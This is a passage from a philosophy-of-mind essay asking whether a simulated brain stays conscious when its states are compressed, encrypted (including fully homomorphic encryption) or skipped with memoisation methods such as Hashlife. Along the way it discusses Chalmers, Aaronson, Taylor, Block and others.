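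In field theories of consciousness, the relevant physical detail lies outside the neurons. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden proposes that consciousness is the brain's electromagnetic field. Billions of neurons process information separately, but their field combines it in one physical thing, which might explain why experience seems unified. The field can also influence when neurons fire, so it could affect what people do. A computer has an electromagnetic field too, but its shape depends on where the circuits are, not on which simulated neurons are neighbours. Compressing the neural states would change the computer's field without making it any less like a brain's.

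EuanMcLean argues in *Is the mind a program?* (2024) that so many small mechanisms in the brain might matter for consciousness that at least one of them probably does. Seth Herd, who has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, replies in the comments that consciousness would then be so fragile that people would lose it near a magnet or when their electrolytes were out of balance. Steven Byrnes adds that turning up his thermostat by a tenth of a degree would slightly change how his synapses behaved and eventually change the course of his thoughts, but he would still have the same kind of consciousness. So a physical detail can affect which thoughts someone has without affecting whether they are conscious.

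If a mind requires fine physical detail, the effect of compression depends on what the simulation includes. A program that models only spikes has left out what matters before any compression. If it also models the chemistry, a functionalist might accept that it has a mind, and lossless compression would preserve every value. But run-length encoding would save even less space than it does with voltages alone, because neurons could share an entry only if they also matched in every chemical concentration. McFadden would not accept that even this simulation has a mind, because it contains numbers describing a field rather than the field itself.

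### The one-to-one claim

An ordinary simulation might satisfy the one-to-one claim until a programmer compresses it. Few philosophers defend the claim outright, but Shiller (2026) explores something close to it in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, without endorsing it. He calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that particular pieces of hardware perform the major parts of its algorithm, keep the same jobs over time, and work for that system alone. A chip made for mining Bitcoin fits this description because each circuit always performs the same part of the calculation. Brains seem to fit it fairly well, since the visual cortex handles vision year after year, although neuroscientists dispute how specialised brain regions are. Ordinary computers do not fit it, because their programs share processors and their data gets moved around.

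Shiller cares about this partly because of its implications for survival. Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne think that a person continues to exist for as long as their capacity for consciousness does. Shiller suggests that if different hardware supplied that capacity at each moment, each moment might belong to a different individual. A storage format that kept moving the computation between pieces of hardware could then affect whether a simulated woman survives, even if every moment felt the same. However, Dainton and Bayne allow that a capacity might outlast the material it started in.

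However, the parts Shiller means are usually bigger than neurons. His main example is the global workspace, a structure that, according to one theory of consciousness, broadcasts information to the rest of the brain. If a chip had a region dedicated to the workspace, a programmer could compress the neural states in that region without moving the workspace elsewhere.

Brinz comes closer to individual neurons by examining what it takes to duplicate a brain instead of simulating it. A simulation only has to share the mathematical structure of a model of its target. A duplicate must also have the measurable properties that the model describes and change through the same kind of causal process. A laptop that runs a model of a forest fire only simulates the fire. Students who light and remove candles on a chessboard according to the model's rules also only simulate it, because they spread the fire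 themselves. If they instead place matches close enough for each to light the next, the board duplicates the fire.

Brinz applies this to a published model of the mammalian brain with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. A duplicate would need, among other things, ion transport and synapses that respond to dopamine, which is something like the material claim. But Brinz also considers duplicating only the brain's computations, which doesn't require any particular material. Each variable has to correspond to a measurable quantity that rises and falls in proportion to it, and the quantities for connected neurons and synapses have to act on each other directly. A machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys can do this for a tiny network, but a digital computer can't. For example, when a stored number rises from 3 to 4, its binary form changes from 011 to 100, so fewer memory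 cells are charged even though the number is larger.

The toy row meets half of this standard. Its neurons are only ever on or off, so a charged cell can stand directly for a firing neuron. But on an ordinary computer, the cells for neighbouring neurons do not act on each other directly, so even the uncompressed row is only a simulation. If an engineer wired each cell to the next, the row would become a duplicate, and replacing the cells with counters would turn it back into a simulation. Brinz does not claim that consciousness requires duplication, but for someone who thinks it does, compression would matter on the wired hardware and not on an ordinary computer.

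### Chips that share their circuits

Neuromorphic chips, whose designs borrow from the nervous system, help illustrate what the one-to-one claim requires. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 analogue neuron circuits, each with a voltage that behaves like a neuron's. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has just over a million neurons on 4,096 cores. Each core has separate memory for each of its 256 neurons but only one circuit to update them. Sharing the circuit saves a lot of space, and silicon is fast enough for it to update all 256 neurons in turn every millisecond.

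Counts of "hardware neurons" can therefore be misleading. A machine called SpiNNaker2 has up to ten million processor cores, each running software that updates many neurons, but Brinz counts each core as one hardware neuron.

| Design | Own memory for each neuron? | Own circuit? | Own update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TrueNorth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary computer, one cell per neuron | Yes, but it can move | No | Yes |
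| Ordinary computer, updated while compressed | No | No | No |

TrueNorth performs the 256 updates one after another, so each neuron still has its own process. Someone who takes the one-to-one claim literally can accept that. With run-length encoding, a single change to a count replaces the separate updates for a whole run. Someone who requires a separate circuit for each neuron has to reject TrueNorth and every ordinary computer, whatever storage format they use. Compression decides the question only for people who think neurons may share a processor but not a record or an update.

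This position has some merit, because the memory holds whatever differs between neurons, while the shared circuit applies the same rule to all of them. But two neurons in the same run also do not differ while the run lasts.

### Organisation in the machine's own dynamics

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma, proposes a more exact test. A machine has the same organisation as a brain if one can match up their states, inputs, possible interventions and readouts so that matching interventions always have matching effects. The states must also be the machine's own, meaning that each group of physical states that counts as one computational state must affect how the machine responds when someone disturbs it.

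Kanai and Ma illustrate the test with two on–off variables, *x* and *y*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if the input is 1. A machine with two registers and an unfolded circuit with a fresh pair of elements for every step can both do this, with identical outputs. Someone can hold *y* at 0 in the first machine by fixing one register, but in the unfolded circuit they have to fix a different element for each step. Because no single intervention on the circuit matches fixing the register, Kanai and Ma conclude that the two machines differ in organisation.

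They do not discuss compressed storage, but the same difficulty arises with the toy row. With one cell per neuron, a programmer can hold neuron 10 silent by fixing one cell. Suppose she does this while neurons 3, 9, 11 and 12 are firing. The compressed list is then (2, 1, 5, 1, 1, 2, 4), and the fifth entry stands for neuron 10. Five steps later the list should be (2, 7, 1, 6), where the third entry stands for neuron 10, so there is no single entry she can fix to keep the neuron silent. On a strict reading of the test, the program that updates compressed states therefore fails, even though its states and transitions match the row's perfectly. A program that unpacks the row into the same sixteen cells before every update should pass, because she can fix the tenth cell.

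Kanai and Ma leave two questions open, and the answer to either could reverse this result. The first is at which scale organisation matters. Unlike IIT, they allow that a system might be conscious at several scales at once. If organisation matters at the scale of brain regions, a programmer could pass the test by compressing each region separately, as with Chalmers's condition. The second is what a computer's natural units are. Kanai and Ma suggest that they might be combinations of hardware elements rather than the elements themselves. The state of neuron 10 is a combination of the counters, so a defender of compression could call it one of the machine's natural units, while an opponent would say that it exists only for the decoder.

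### What a conscious compressed brain would refute

Nobody can observe that a compressed brain is conscious. The case for thinking so is that the uncompressed simulation is conscious and that compression makes no difference. Searle and McFadden can accept the second premise and still deny that either version is conscious. If a compressed brain were conscious, the material claim would certainly be false, since the brain would be running on ordinary chips, and it might seem that minds could not depend on fine physical detail at all.

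Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that simulations could have roughly humanlike experiences at 10 per cent. Becoming certain that compression was harmless would give him no reason to raise it. Kanai and Ma would ask all three what the tissue, the field or the fine detail contributes that a computer could not. That is a fair question, but it applies equally to an uncompressed simulation with a cell for every neuron.

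Only a defender of the one-to-one claim has to say that compression can be harmful. A conscious compressed brain would refute that claim if the program never restored a separate record for each neuron, but not if it unpacked the neurons before every update. A conscious simulation would refute the fine-detail claim if it modeled only spikes, but not if it also tracked each neuron's chemistry.

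## How much work the decoder may do

A defender of compression has to say which decoders count. Moravec accepts all of them, and on that policy a rock contains every possible mind, as Putnam's argument shows. If no decoder counted, a neuron's state would have to be plainly there in the hardware, and even an uncompressed simulation with one memory cell per neuron would fail. A memory cell contains an electric charge, and reading it as a 0 or a 1 requires a rule for which charges stand for which digit. Many computers also scramble data on the way to the memory chips, because some regular patterns of bits cause electrical trouble. They combine the data with a pseudorandom string of digits, then undo this when the processor reads it. Anyone who believes in simulated minds but not in minds in rocks therefore has to accept some decoders and reject others.

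### From raw bits to whole histories

To read raw bits, the decoder needs only the rule for interpreting charges and a list of which memory cell holds each neuron's state. To read run lengths, it must also add up counts, which takes a few lines of code whether there are sixteen neurons or 86 billion.

Other kinds of compression can require the decoder to do much more. A ZIP file replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so the decoder has to follow the references. Stronger methods predict each piece of data with a model and store only the corrections. A better model leaves less to store and more for the decoder to do. With a perfect model of a brain, the decoder would do everything, as it does for the clock and sixteen switches.

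Encryption adds a different burden. The decoder may be small and quick, but it needs a key that the stored data do not reveal.

In the most extreme case, the decoder stores the brain's whole history in a table, and the rock or clock it supposedly decodes supplies only the time. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, a table of one second of spikes in a human brain would fill nearly 11 terabytes.

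### Four possible limits

One way to exclude such tables is to require a short decoder, since a table grows with every second of history. A run-length decoder would meet this requirement, but so would the decoder for the clock and switches, which only has to apply the rule for neurons once per tick.

A limit on speed deals with that device better. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies such a limit to the claim that a waterfall could count as playing chess. Someone could translate a chess problem into a starting state for the waterfall, let the water fall, and translate the result back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the translation would have to solve the chess problem itself and would make no real use of the waterfall. His argument also covers procedures that use the waterfall many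 times, with each result used to set up the next fall.

This suggests testing a simulated brain by comparing the decoder's work with the simulation's. In a human brain with 100 trillion synapses whose neurons fire once a second on average, about 86 million neurons fire in each millisecond. A run-length decoder can find them with roughly two additions for each. Delivering their spikes takes about 100 billion operations, because each neuron has more than a thousand synapses, so the decoder does well under 1 per cent of the work. With the clock and switches, the decoder has to do all the simulation's work. For one simulated second, it would have to perform 100 trillion operations, and the device would have supplied nothing new except the number 1,000.

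The speed limit wouldn't exclude a clock that "ran" the toy row, because the row is so simple that a decoder can skip the intermediate steps by lengthening each firing run by the number of ticks. The limit excludes clocks only for systems with no such shortcut, which presumably include brains. There is also no obvious cut-off for a predictive method that leaves half of the work to the decoder.

Someone might instead require one fixed rule for all states, so that nobody can adjust the decoder from moment to moment to get the desired answer, or require that the machine preserve counterfactuals, as Chalmers does. A recording shows why the last requirement is necessary. If a computer plays back a stored list of a brain's states, with one cell per neuron, the decoder is short, fast and fixed. But if a programmer silences neuron 12 during playback, neuron 13 still fires on schedule, even if it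 needed input from neuron 12 to fire in the brain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* likewise denies that a movie of a brain is conscious.

| What holds the states | Short decoder? | Fast decoder? | One fixed rule? | Counterfactuals preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell per neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run lengths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording of one history | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
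| Clock and switches, for a brain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rock and a table of one history | No | Yes | No | No |

Run-length encoding passes all four tests. Its decoder is short and fast, it applies the same rule to every list of counts, and the update is correct from every starting state. The speed and counterfactual tests alone exclude the bad cases in the table, so a functionalist could adopt only those two and would have no reason to object to the compressed row.

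### A key that turns any row into any other

Encryption seems to threaten this result, because a key can do a surprising amount even when the decoder is simple. Take the row 0000000011110000 and the key 1010011001011100. Combine them digit by digit with XOR, which gives 1 only where two digits differ. The result is

1010011010101100.

Applying the key again restores the row. But decoding the same string with the key 1010011010101100 gives sixteen silent neurons, and decoding it with 1000011001011100 gives the original row with neuron 3 firing as well. For any string and any row, XORing the two gives a key that turns one into the other, so no one can tell from the string alone which neurons are firing. If whoever decodes the string may also choose a new key at each step, a string that never changes can yield the row's entire history, because the keys contain that history.

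Things are different if the programmer chooses one key, keeps it, and changes the update rules to match. A 0 in the key then means that the neuron's cell works as usual. A 1 means that its two values have swapped meanings, so that 1 stands for silent and 0 for firing. In the original row, a neuron fires if it or its left neighbour is firing. The new rule for each cell depends on two digits of the key:

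| Key digit for the neuron | Key digit for its left neighbour | New value of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | own value OR neighbour's value |
| 1 | 1 | own value AND neighbour's value |
| 1 | 0 | own value AND NOT neighbour's value |
| 0 | 1 | own value OR NOT neighbour's value |

Neurons 12 and 13 both have a 1 in the key. Cell 13 holds 1 and cell 12 holds 0, so cell 13 becomes 1 AND 0, which is 0. No other cell changes, and the string is now 1010011010100100. With the key, this decodes to 0000000011111000, the correct next row.

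The string looks like noise, yet every neuron has its own cell, and each cell depends on the same neighbour as before. This version satisfies even the strict condition that the compressed row fails. The programmer has only relabelled each neuron's two values, much as an engineer might use a low voltage in certain cells to mean "firing". The key is also no longer secret, because anyone who knows the rule for neurons can work it out from which cells use AND and which use OR.

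The key could turn a given string into any of the 65,536 rows because it was as long as a row. If the key were four digits repeated four times, there would be only sixteen keys, so a given string could decode to at most sixteen rows. Likewise, a key of a few thousand digits could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible states of 86 billion neurons. Decoding any string into any state therefore requires a decoder about as long as the state, and if the key changes at each step, the decoder must be about as long as the whole history.

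### Computing on data without decrypting them

Fully homomorphic encryption is a harder case. Ordinarily, a computer has to decrypt data before it can do anything useful with them, but this method lets it do any computation on the encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. *Representation biases* (2025) describes how each step turns one encrypted state into another, which decrypts to the state that the original program would have reached. The compressed row satisfies the same equation, with decoding in place of decryption. Fully homomorphic encryption is still too slow for many practical uses.

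Such schemes can have a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting. The computer never needs the secret key, and unlike the relabelled row's update rules, its rules don't reveal the key. To anyone without the secret key, the encrypted data look like random digits, and no known method could recover the original in a feasible time.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson presents a puzzle that his former student Andy Drucker devised. Suppose someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy, so that everyone here sees a computer shuffling gibberish. The puzzle is whether that computer is producing your consciousness.

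Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a sharper version of the puzzle, which comes from Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. If the encrypted Alice has experiences, she sees the emails as plain text, although decrypting them from outside would take an impossibly long time. She cannot tell anyone what she read, because an outsider who could understand her would have broken the encryption. Running the computation backwards would return her to her unencrypted state, but she would no longer remember the emails.

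Gottesman was targeting a physics argument about what observers could learn inside a simulated black hole. Aaronson takes from the story that the puzzle is about which physical systems count as Alice, which makes it a question in the philosophy of mind. In the comments on his post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the encrypted Alice experiences nothing unless she knows the secret key. Kosoy holds that a program is running only if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different, and she judges this by Alice's own model of the world. Alice cannot predict how any choice of hers would affect the encrypted digits, so in her model nothing depends on her. A compressed Alice would pass this test, because she could easily work out how the counts would change. But it is odd to make someone's experience depend on her grasp of cryptography, and most people who feel pain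 could not predict what their neurons will do either.

### Aaronson's physical condition

Aaronson suggests, though he says he does not know if this is correct, that a conscious system must take part in the "arrow of time" by continually and irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records. He contrasts this with systems that have a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning that an outsider could copy a digital description of the system without destroying the system, and use that description to predict everything except some well-understood noise. Ordinary computers have such a layer, but he thinks it is an open question whether brains do.

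On this view, Drucker's puzzle may not arise. The encrypted computer would be conscious only if it amplified fluctuations as the condition requires, but there would then be no reason to expect those fluctuations to be encrypted, and they would leak information.

Aaronson accepts that one might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain whether something had met the condition, in case the apparently permanent records turned out to be reversible. The condition also doesn't distinguish between storage formats. A brain simulation on a digital computer can be copied and restored from a backup whether it stores cells, counts or encrypted digits, so under this condition all three versions would lack consciousness for the same reason.

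His more general warning applies directly to functionalists. Aaronson thinks that once someone asks what counts as a simulation, it no longer seems obvious, as it does to many people, that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a conscious person would be conscious. If heavy encryption is acceptable, it is harder to explain why the machine has to run at all, or why a description of your life somewhere in the digits of π is not enough. Limiting the decoder is one way to avoid these problems. To find your life in π, you would have to specify where to look, which would almost certainly take about as many digits as writing the life down. The digits would also preserve no counterfactuals.

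### Moving the key away

Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no decryption key exists. Her post has eleven steps, and for nearly all of them she names the views that would lead someone to reject that step.

| Step | Claim | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a true physics that describes every possible physical state. | Sceptics about even an ideal physics |
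| 2 | There are facts about minds, at least about what they believe. | Those who deny that mental states exist |
| 3 | A full account of reality would settle both the physical and the mental facts. | Those who doubt that one reality underlies both |
| 4 | Each physical state goes with exactly one mental state. | Believers in souls that act on matter, or in real zombies |
| 5 | A digital computer can be conscious. | Those who think only organic matter can be |
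| 6 | Secure homomorphic encryption is physically possible. | Those who expect some fast way to break every scheme |
| 7 | Encrypting a conscious program leaves it conscious if the key is nearby. | Functionalists who are choosy about encodings |
| 8 | Moving the key away, up to a light-year, makes no difference. | Those who think that distance could end or dim the experience |
| 9 | Destroying the distant key makes no difference. | Those who let consciousness depend on faraway events |
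| 10 | The mind then knows things that nobody could feasibly work out from the present physical state. | Those who bring in the distant past, or doubt that the mind knows anything |
| 11 | So either minds outrun reality, or reality outruns physics. | Those who reject an earlier step |

Taylor defends step 7 by arguing that one can't get something from nothing. A company might employ simulated people and encrypt them while they work, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The decrypted results might include thoughtful papers about consciousness. Taylor doubts that encryption could have removed the experience and left the papers. The same reasoning supports step 8. If the experience stopped when the key was too far away, someone could fetch the key afterwards and find a complete record of a conscious life that nobody had lived. She imagines moving the key a centimetre at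 a time, so an opponent has to name the centimetre at which consciousness ends or say that it fades with distance, even though the computer does exactly the same thing throughout.

"Something from nothing" is less persuasive to people who already think that a simulation can write such papers without feeling anything. A supporter of integrated information theory would have rejected step 5. But the argument is good for functionalists who have accepted that step, because the encrypted computer does all the brain simulation and the decoder only translates.

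The last two steps are weaker. Taylor offers three ways to understand the result. In the first, the contents of the encrypted mind cannot be worked out efficiently even from complete knowledge of reality. In the second, whatever underlies physics can compute things that no physical computer could. In the third, reality contains information that a description of the physics leaves out. She thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems and finds the first the least intuitive.

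But the first seems harmless. A reader called J Bostock replies that there is no reason to expect someone who knew a brain's physical state to be able to compute its contents efficiently. The physical state can determine a fact without making it easy to calculate. The product of two large primes determines what the primes are, even if nobody can find them, and it would be strange to conclude that the primes are something over and above the product. Taylor wants an efficient route because, if some process produces her experiences, the work must happen somewhere. In the encrypted case, the computer does that work by carrying out every step of the simulation. Only an outsider has to break the code, and nothing suggests that the experience depends on anyone doing so.

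### One calculation, two people

A different argument concludes that encryption rules out simulated experience altogether. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use a simple scheme in which a bit *x* becomes the number *x* + *pq*, where *p* is a secret prime and *q* is any non-zero whole number. To decrypt, one divides by *p* and keeps the remainder. A single number can then stand for different bits under different keys:

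| Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 | Encrypted number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |

The computer updates the numbers with ordinary arithmetic. For example, it calculates *a* OR *b* as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), whichever key applies. The paper shows that suitable numbers exist for any two different primes.

Their argument begins with a person who watches a video and responds to it, and a program that responds to every video just as the person would.

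1. Assume that if two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, they have the same experiences.
2. The program then has one experience when its input shows someone asking its name, and a very different one when it shows a cat playing with yarn.
3. Encrypt both videos as one list of numbers, so that one key yields the question and the other yields the cat, and run the encrypted program on the list.
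4. With the first key, the whole procedure behaves like the program watching the question, so by step 1 it has that experience. With the second key, it has the experience of watching the cat.
5. But the computer does exactly the same thing in both cases. If encrypting the input adds nothing to the experience, the two experiences must be the same, which contradicts step 2.

They conclude that the assumption in step 1 is false. If encrypting the input does add something, then the experience depends on where the numbers came from. The same list could have come from a random number generator, and nobody would know which origin was right. They therefore think deliberate simulation would still be impossible.

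The toy row suggests a better explanation. The same numbers can give the usual row, 0000000011110000, under key 3 and a row in which only neuron 3 is firing under key 5. The numbers for neurons 9 to 12 are then 10, the number for neuron 3 is 6, and the rest are 15. For neuron 13, the OR of 15 and 10 is −125, which leaves a remainder of 1 under key 3 and 0 under key 5. For neuron 4, the OR of 15 and 6 is −69, which leaves 0 under key 3 and 1 under key 5. So neuron 13 correctly starts firing in the first row, and neuron 4 correctly starts firing in the second.

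The computer is running two rows at once. Someone could silence neuron 12 in the first row, by changing a 10 to 15, without touching the second. Each cell must have room for at least four different numbers, which takes at least two bits, so the combined rows take up at least as much space as two separate ones. Wegloop and Vach point out that the scheme could support two video calls at once. If two callers can talk to two simulated people, it is natural to think there are two people, each with their own experience, which removes the contradiction.

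They treat this reply as a rule that a computation creates every experience it can be interpreted as simulating, and they object that the rule implies far too many experiences. In a box of shaken sand, one can choose a set of grains whose positions match any given input, and there are so many possible choices that some set will soon match the right output too. Under the rule, the box would then be simulating someone watching the video. But whoever picks the grains has to know both the input and the output already. With a different input, the same grains would give the wrong answer, so the sand doesn't preserve counterfactuals, whereas the double row preserves them for both rows. With a limit on decoders, one can therefore count two people in the computer without counting any in the sand.

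Someone also had to choose the numbers to fit both rows. If the programmer encrypted the first row with key 3 and picked each *q* at random, a number would give a proper bit under key 5 only two times in five. The chance that all sixteen would do so is about one in 2.3 million, and for a whole brain it is effectively zero. Wegloop and Vach acknowledge that their scheme is not secure. This does not undermine the logic of their argument, which needs only one example. But the example is a way of packing two computations into one, not a general feature of encrypted programs.

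The paper's first assumption is also stronger than most functionalists would accept, because it means that behaviour alone determines what someone experiences. Chalmers, for example, requires the right internal organisation. The paper grants that there may be reasons other than similar behaviour to link an algorithm with an experience, and that simulations might still be conscious in a different way from us.

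### What a secret key changes

The limits on decoders leave unclear whether a suitable decoder merely has to exist or whether someone must also be able to find it. Run lengths meet both requirements, because an engineer who watched the compressed row for a while would notice that the counts always add up to sixteen and could soon work out what they stood for. A securely encrypted brain would meet only the first, because its decoder is short and fast once one has the key, but nobody could find the key by studying the machine.

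If the decoder only has to exist, an encrypted brain meets all four limits, even after someone destroys every copy of the key. The key is a number, and destroying its copies does not change what it would decrypt. Requiring only that the decoder exist fits Taylor's steps 8 and 9, and it is the more natural reading for anyone who thinks that experience belongs to the machine and not to its observers. If someone must be able to find the decoder, whether a simulated woman has a toothache depends on whether certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

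There are better reasons to doubt that the encrypted brain would keep its mind. In a secure scheme, many different strings stand for the same bit, and nothing in the machine's visible behaviour groups them together. Schiller's test would probably exclude the encrypted brain, because swapping two strings that encrypt the same row would change all the later strings. The compressed row should pass that test. An outsider could do only half of the test in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a 0 and put it in place of neuron 10's state, but they cannot read the effect without the secret key.

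In other respects the encrypted brain is closer to the original than the compressed one is. As a commenter on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted* observes, whoever runs an encrypted computation has to know its circuit, so the data are hidden but the program need not be. If the circuit is the brain's own network and the scheme encrypts each bit separately, every neuron has its own encrypted record, and those records depend on one another just as the neurons do. Someone who insists on separate parts could accept this brain and still reject run-length encoding. (The programmer could hide the network as well, by using a circuit for a general-purpose processor and encrypting the brain program as data.)

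So even if encryption is harmless, it doesn't follow that compression is. Doubts about encryption don't carry over to compression either. Those doubts arise because someone studying the machine can't work out what the encrypted digits mean, whereas a list of run lengths is easy to interpret. As far as the decoder's work is concerned, run-length encoding is about as safe as ordinary memory. The remaining objections concern the parts and steps that the machine no longer has.

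## Whether a mind needs steps and parts that are skipped or idle

Compression can save work as well as memory. For example, the run-length program updates the toy row by changing two counts instead of checking sixteen cells. Stronger methods skip steps whose outcome the program already has, or leave out parts that a particular run never uses. If an experience is a process, it may need every step to happen. Some definitions of computation imply that it also needs the parts that do nothing, though it is harder to see why it should.

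### How Hashlife reuses results

Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, describes a program that runs large patterns quickly by never working out the same thing twice. The method is now known as Hashlife:

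1. The program divides the grid into four squares, divides each of those into four, and continues down to single cells. Its record of a square consists of pointers to the records of the four quarters.
2. Before making a new record, the program checks whether it already has one with the same four quarters. If so, it uses the old one, so a thousand identical squares share a single record.
3. Each record also has room for an answer, which is the state of the square's centre at a later time. For a square sixteen cells wide, the answer covers the middle eight-by-eight block four steps later. No influence in Life travels faster than one cell per step, so nothing outside the square can affect that block in time.
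4. For a four-by-four square, the program finds the answer by applying the rule of the game to the four central cells. For a larger square, it combines answers for squares of half the width. Nine overlapping squares take the pattern halfway to the later time. The program then groups their answers into four new squares, which take it the rest of the way.
5. The program keeps the answer in the record. Whenever the same square turns up again, at any place and any time, it reads the answer instead of working it out.

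The same method works on the toy row, with stretches of neurons in place of squares. To find the middle eight neurons of 0000000011110000 four steps later, the program takes three overlapping stretches: 00000000, 00001111 and 11110000. Two steps later, the middle four neurons of each are 0000, 0011 and 1111, which join to make 000000111111. This contains two overlapping stretches of eight, 00000011 and 00111111. After two more steps, their middle four neurons are 0000 and 1111, which join to make the answer, 00001111. The program works out what becomes of 00000000 only once, however many silent stretches the row has and however long they last.

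The savings in memory and time can be very large. Gosper points out that an empty grid about 4.3 billion cells wide needs only 33 records, one for each size of square. His computer ran one pattern for several million steps, and once the pattern had settled down, the speed doubled every two or three minutes. LifeWiki's *HashLife* reports that an ordinary 2 GHz processor took less than 30 seconds to reach generation 6.4 × 10²⁷ of a pattern that works as a Turing machine. Computing every generation at a billion per second would have taken about 200 billion years.

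### Why a brain would gain little

Hashlife needs exact repetition, and brains have very little. Suppose a neuron's state were only whether it is spiking. If each neuron spiked about once a second, a patch of 10,000 neurons would have about ten spikes in a typical millisecond, and there are about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten neurons that could produce them. Including voltages in the state would make an exact match even less likely.

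Influence also spreads too quickly in a brain. In Life, a cell's state four steps from now depends on the 81 cells in the nine-by-nine square around it. A neuron receives signals through about 1,200 synapses on average. If the connections were scattered at random, a neuron could depend on 1.4 million others two connections back, 1.6 billion three connections back, and the whole brain four connections back. Many real connections are local, which slows the spread, but the current state of any patch of cortex still determines that patch's future only briefly.

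A program would rarely find a large piece of a brain's future in its records. The exception is when someone restarts a simulation from a saved state with the same input. If the program kept the results of the first run, it can reproduce a whole simulated afternoon without recomputing any of it.

### Whether anyone lives through the skipped steps

The computer scientist John Regehr asks, in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, whether self-aware creatures in a Game of Life could feel that Hashlife was running their world. It seems to him that they could not, because the rules of their universe stay the same. But if someone can prove that a simulated universe will wind down to a known final state, the program could simply replace the initial state with the final one. Regehr thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree. He suggests that either Hashlife is unsuitable for simulating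 conscious creatures or nobody needs to run the simulation at all.

The creatures would remember the skipped moments either way, so the fact that they would notice nothing proves little. But the two cases differ in more than degree. The first time a pattern appears, Hashlife applies the rule step by step and records the result for later use, so every moment it later skips has already happened somewhere at least once. In the jump to the final state, the moments between the beginning and the end never happen at all. Someone who thinks that experience needs real steps can therefore accept that Hashlife produces experiences the first time a pattern appears and deny that the jump produces any. Whether the second occurrence of a pattern adds to the experience is a separate question, which also arises for copies that a program stores only once.

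One of Regehr's readers has never thought Hashlife genuinely simulates Life, because it skips steps. The reader suggests that a creature's death has been simulated if the program reports it or if someone could in theory retrieve it. Hashlife does well on that test, because Gosper gave his program a command for looking at any place and time, and it computes whatever it needs to show what is there. But anyone with the initial state and the rule could also work out any death, even if the program had never run. The test therefore needs a limit on how much work retrieval may involve, just as a decoder needs a limit on how much work it may do.

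Regehr prefers the idea that every mathematically describable world already exists, and a simulation only lets us view one of them. This is close to Moravec's view. Another reader objects that it leaves the original question unanswered. If someone punches you and wants to know whether it hurt, learning that the multiverse contains every possible painful punch doesn't tell them.

Regehr also describes Time Warp, a technique that computes extra steps instead of skipping some. Some processors run ahead of others, and if a message arrives late, the program goes back and repeats the affected steps. A simulated person might suffer an injury twice or come back from the dead, and would remember only the final version. If skipping steps removes experiences, then running steps and later discarding them presumably adds experiences that nobody remembers.

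Pauses are less of a problem, because every step still happens and each one leads to the next. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a computer that performs one step every thousand years and lies in scattered pieces between steps. He finds it very odd that such a machine could have an experience lasting billions of years, but he sees no way to turn that oddness into an argument.

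### From a simulation to a recording

A programmer who saves work by reusing some results could go further and store all of them in advance, leaving no simulation to run. For the toy row, a table giving the next state for each of the 65,536 possible states would take about 131 kilobytes. For 86 billion neurons, each either on or off, the number of entries would have about 26 billion digits.

A program with this table still goes through every state of the row. If somebody silences a neuron, the program looks up a different entry and gets the right result. It even meets Chalmers's conditions if the current row is stored in sixteen separate cells. But it looks up the whole next row at once, and no longer computes neuron 13's firing from neuron 12's.

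The philosopher Ned Block described a more drastic lookup table in 1981. His machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. Although the machine would talk like a person, Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence belonged to the people who had chosen the conversations. No part of the machine represents a neuron, so nobody could test the effect of silencing one.

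A recording has the opposite fault, because it contains every state of every neuron but responds to nothing. Suppose someone turned a recording into an animated image, with one frame for each millisecond and one black or white pixel for each of 86 billion neurons. Each frame would be about 293,000 pixels wide and tall, and a thousand frames would show one second of brain activity. Someone who denies that simulations can have minds could argue that if reproducing the activity were enough for consciousness, this image would be conscious, and that this is absurd.

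A functionalist can agree that it is absurd to call a recording conscious, because deleting a pixel from one frame would leave the next frame unchanged. For the same reason, a video of someone playing a computer game is not a copy of the game. The computation that produced the frames may have been conscious, but the frames are only a record of it.

The opponent can't restore the dependence by describing each pixel as a function of the pixels in the previous frame, because too many functions fit the recording. The toy row's run from 0000000011110000 passes through only five states, so a recording of it doesn't determine the transitions from the other 65,531. The recording fits both the usual rule and a rule on which the whole row falls silent as soon as neuron 3 fires.

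| Design | Does every state occur? | Do old states produce new ones? | Right response to a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
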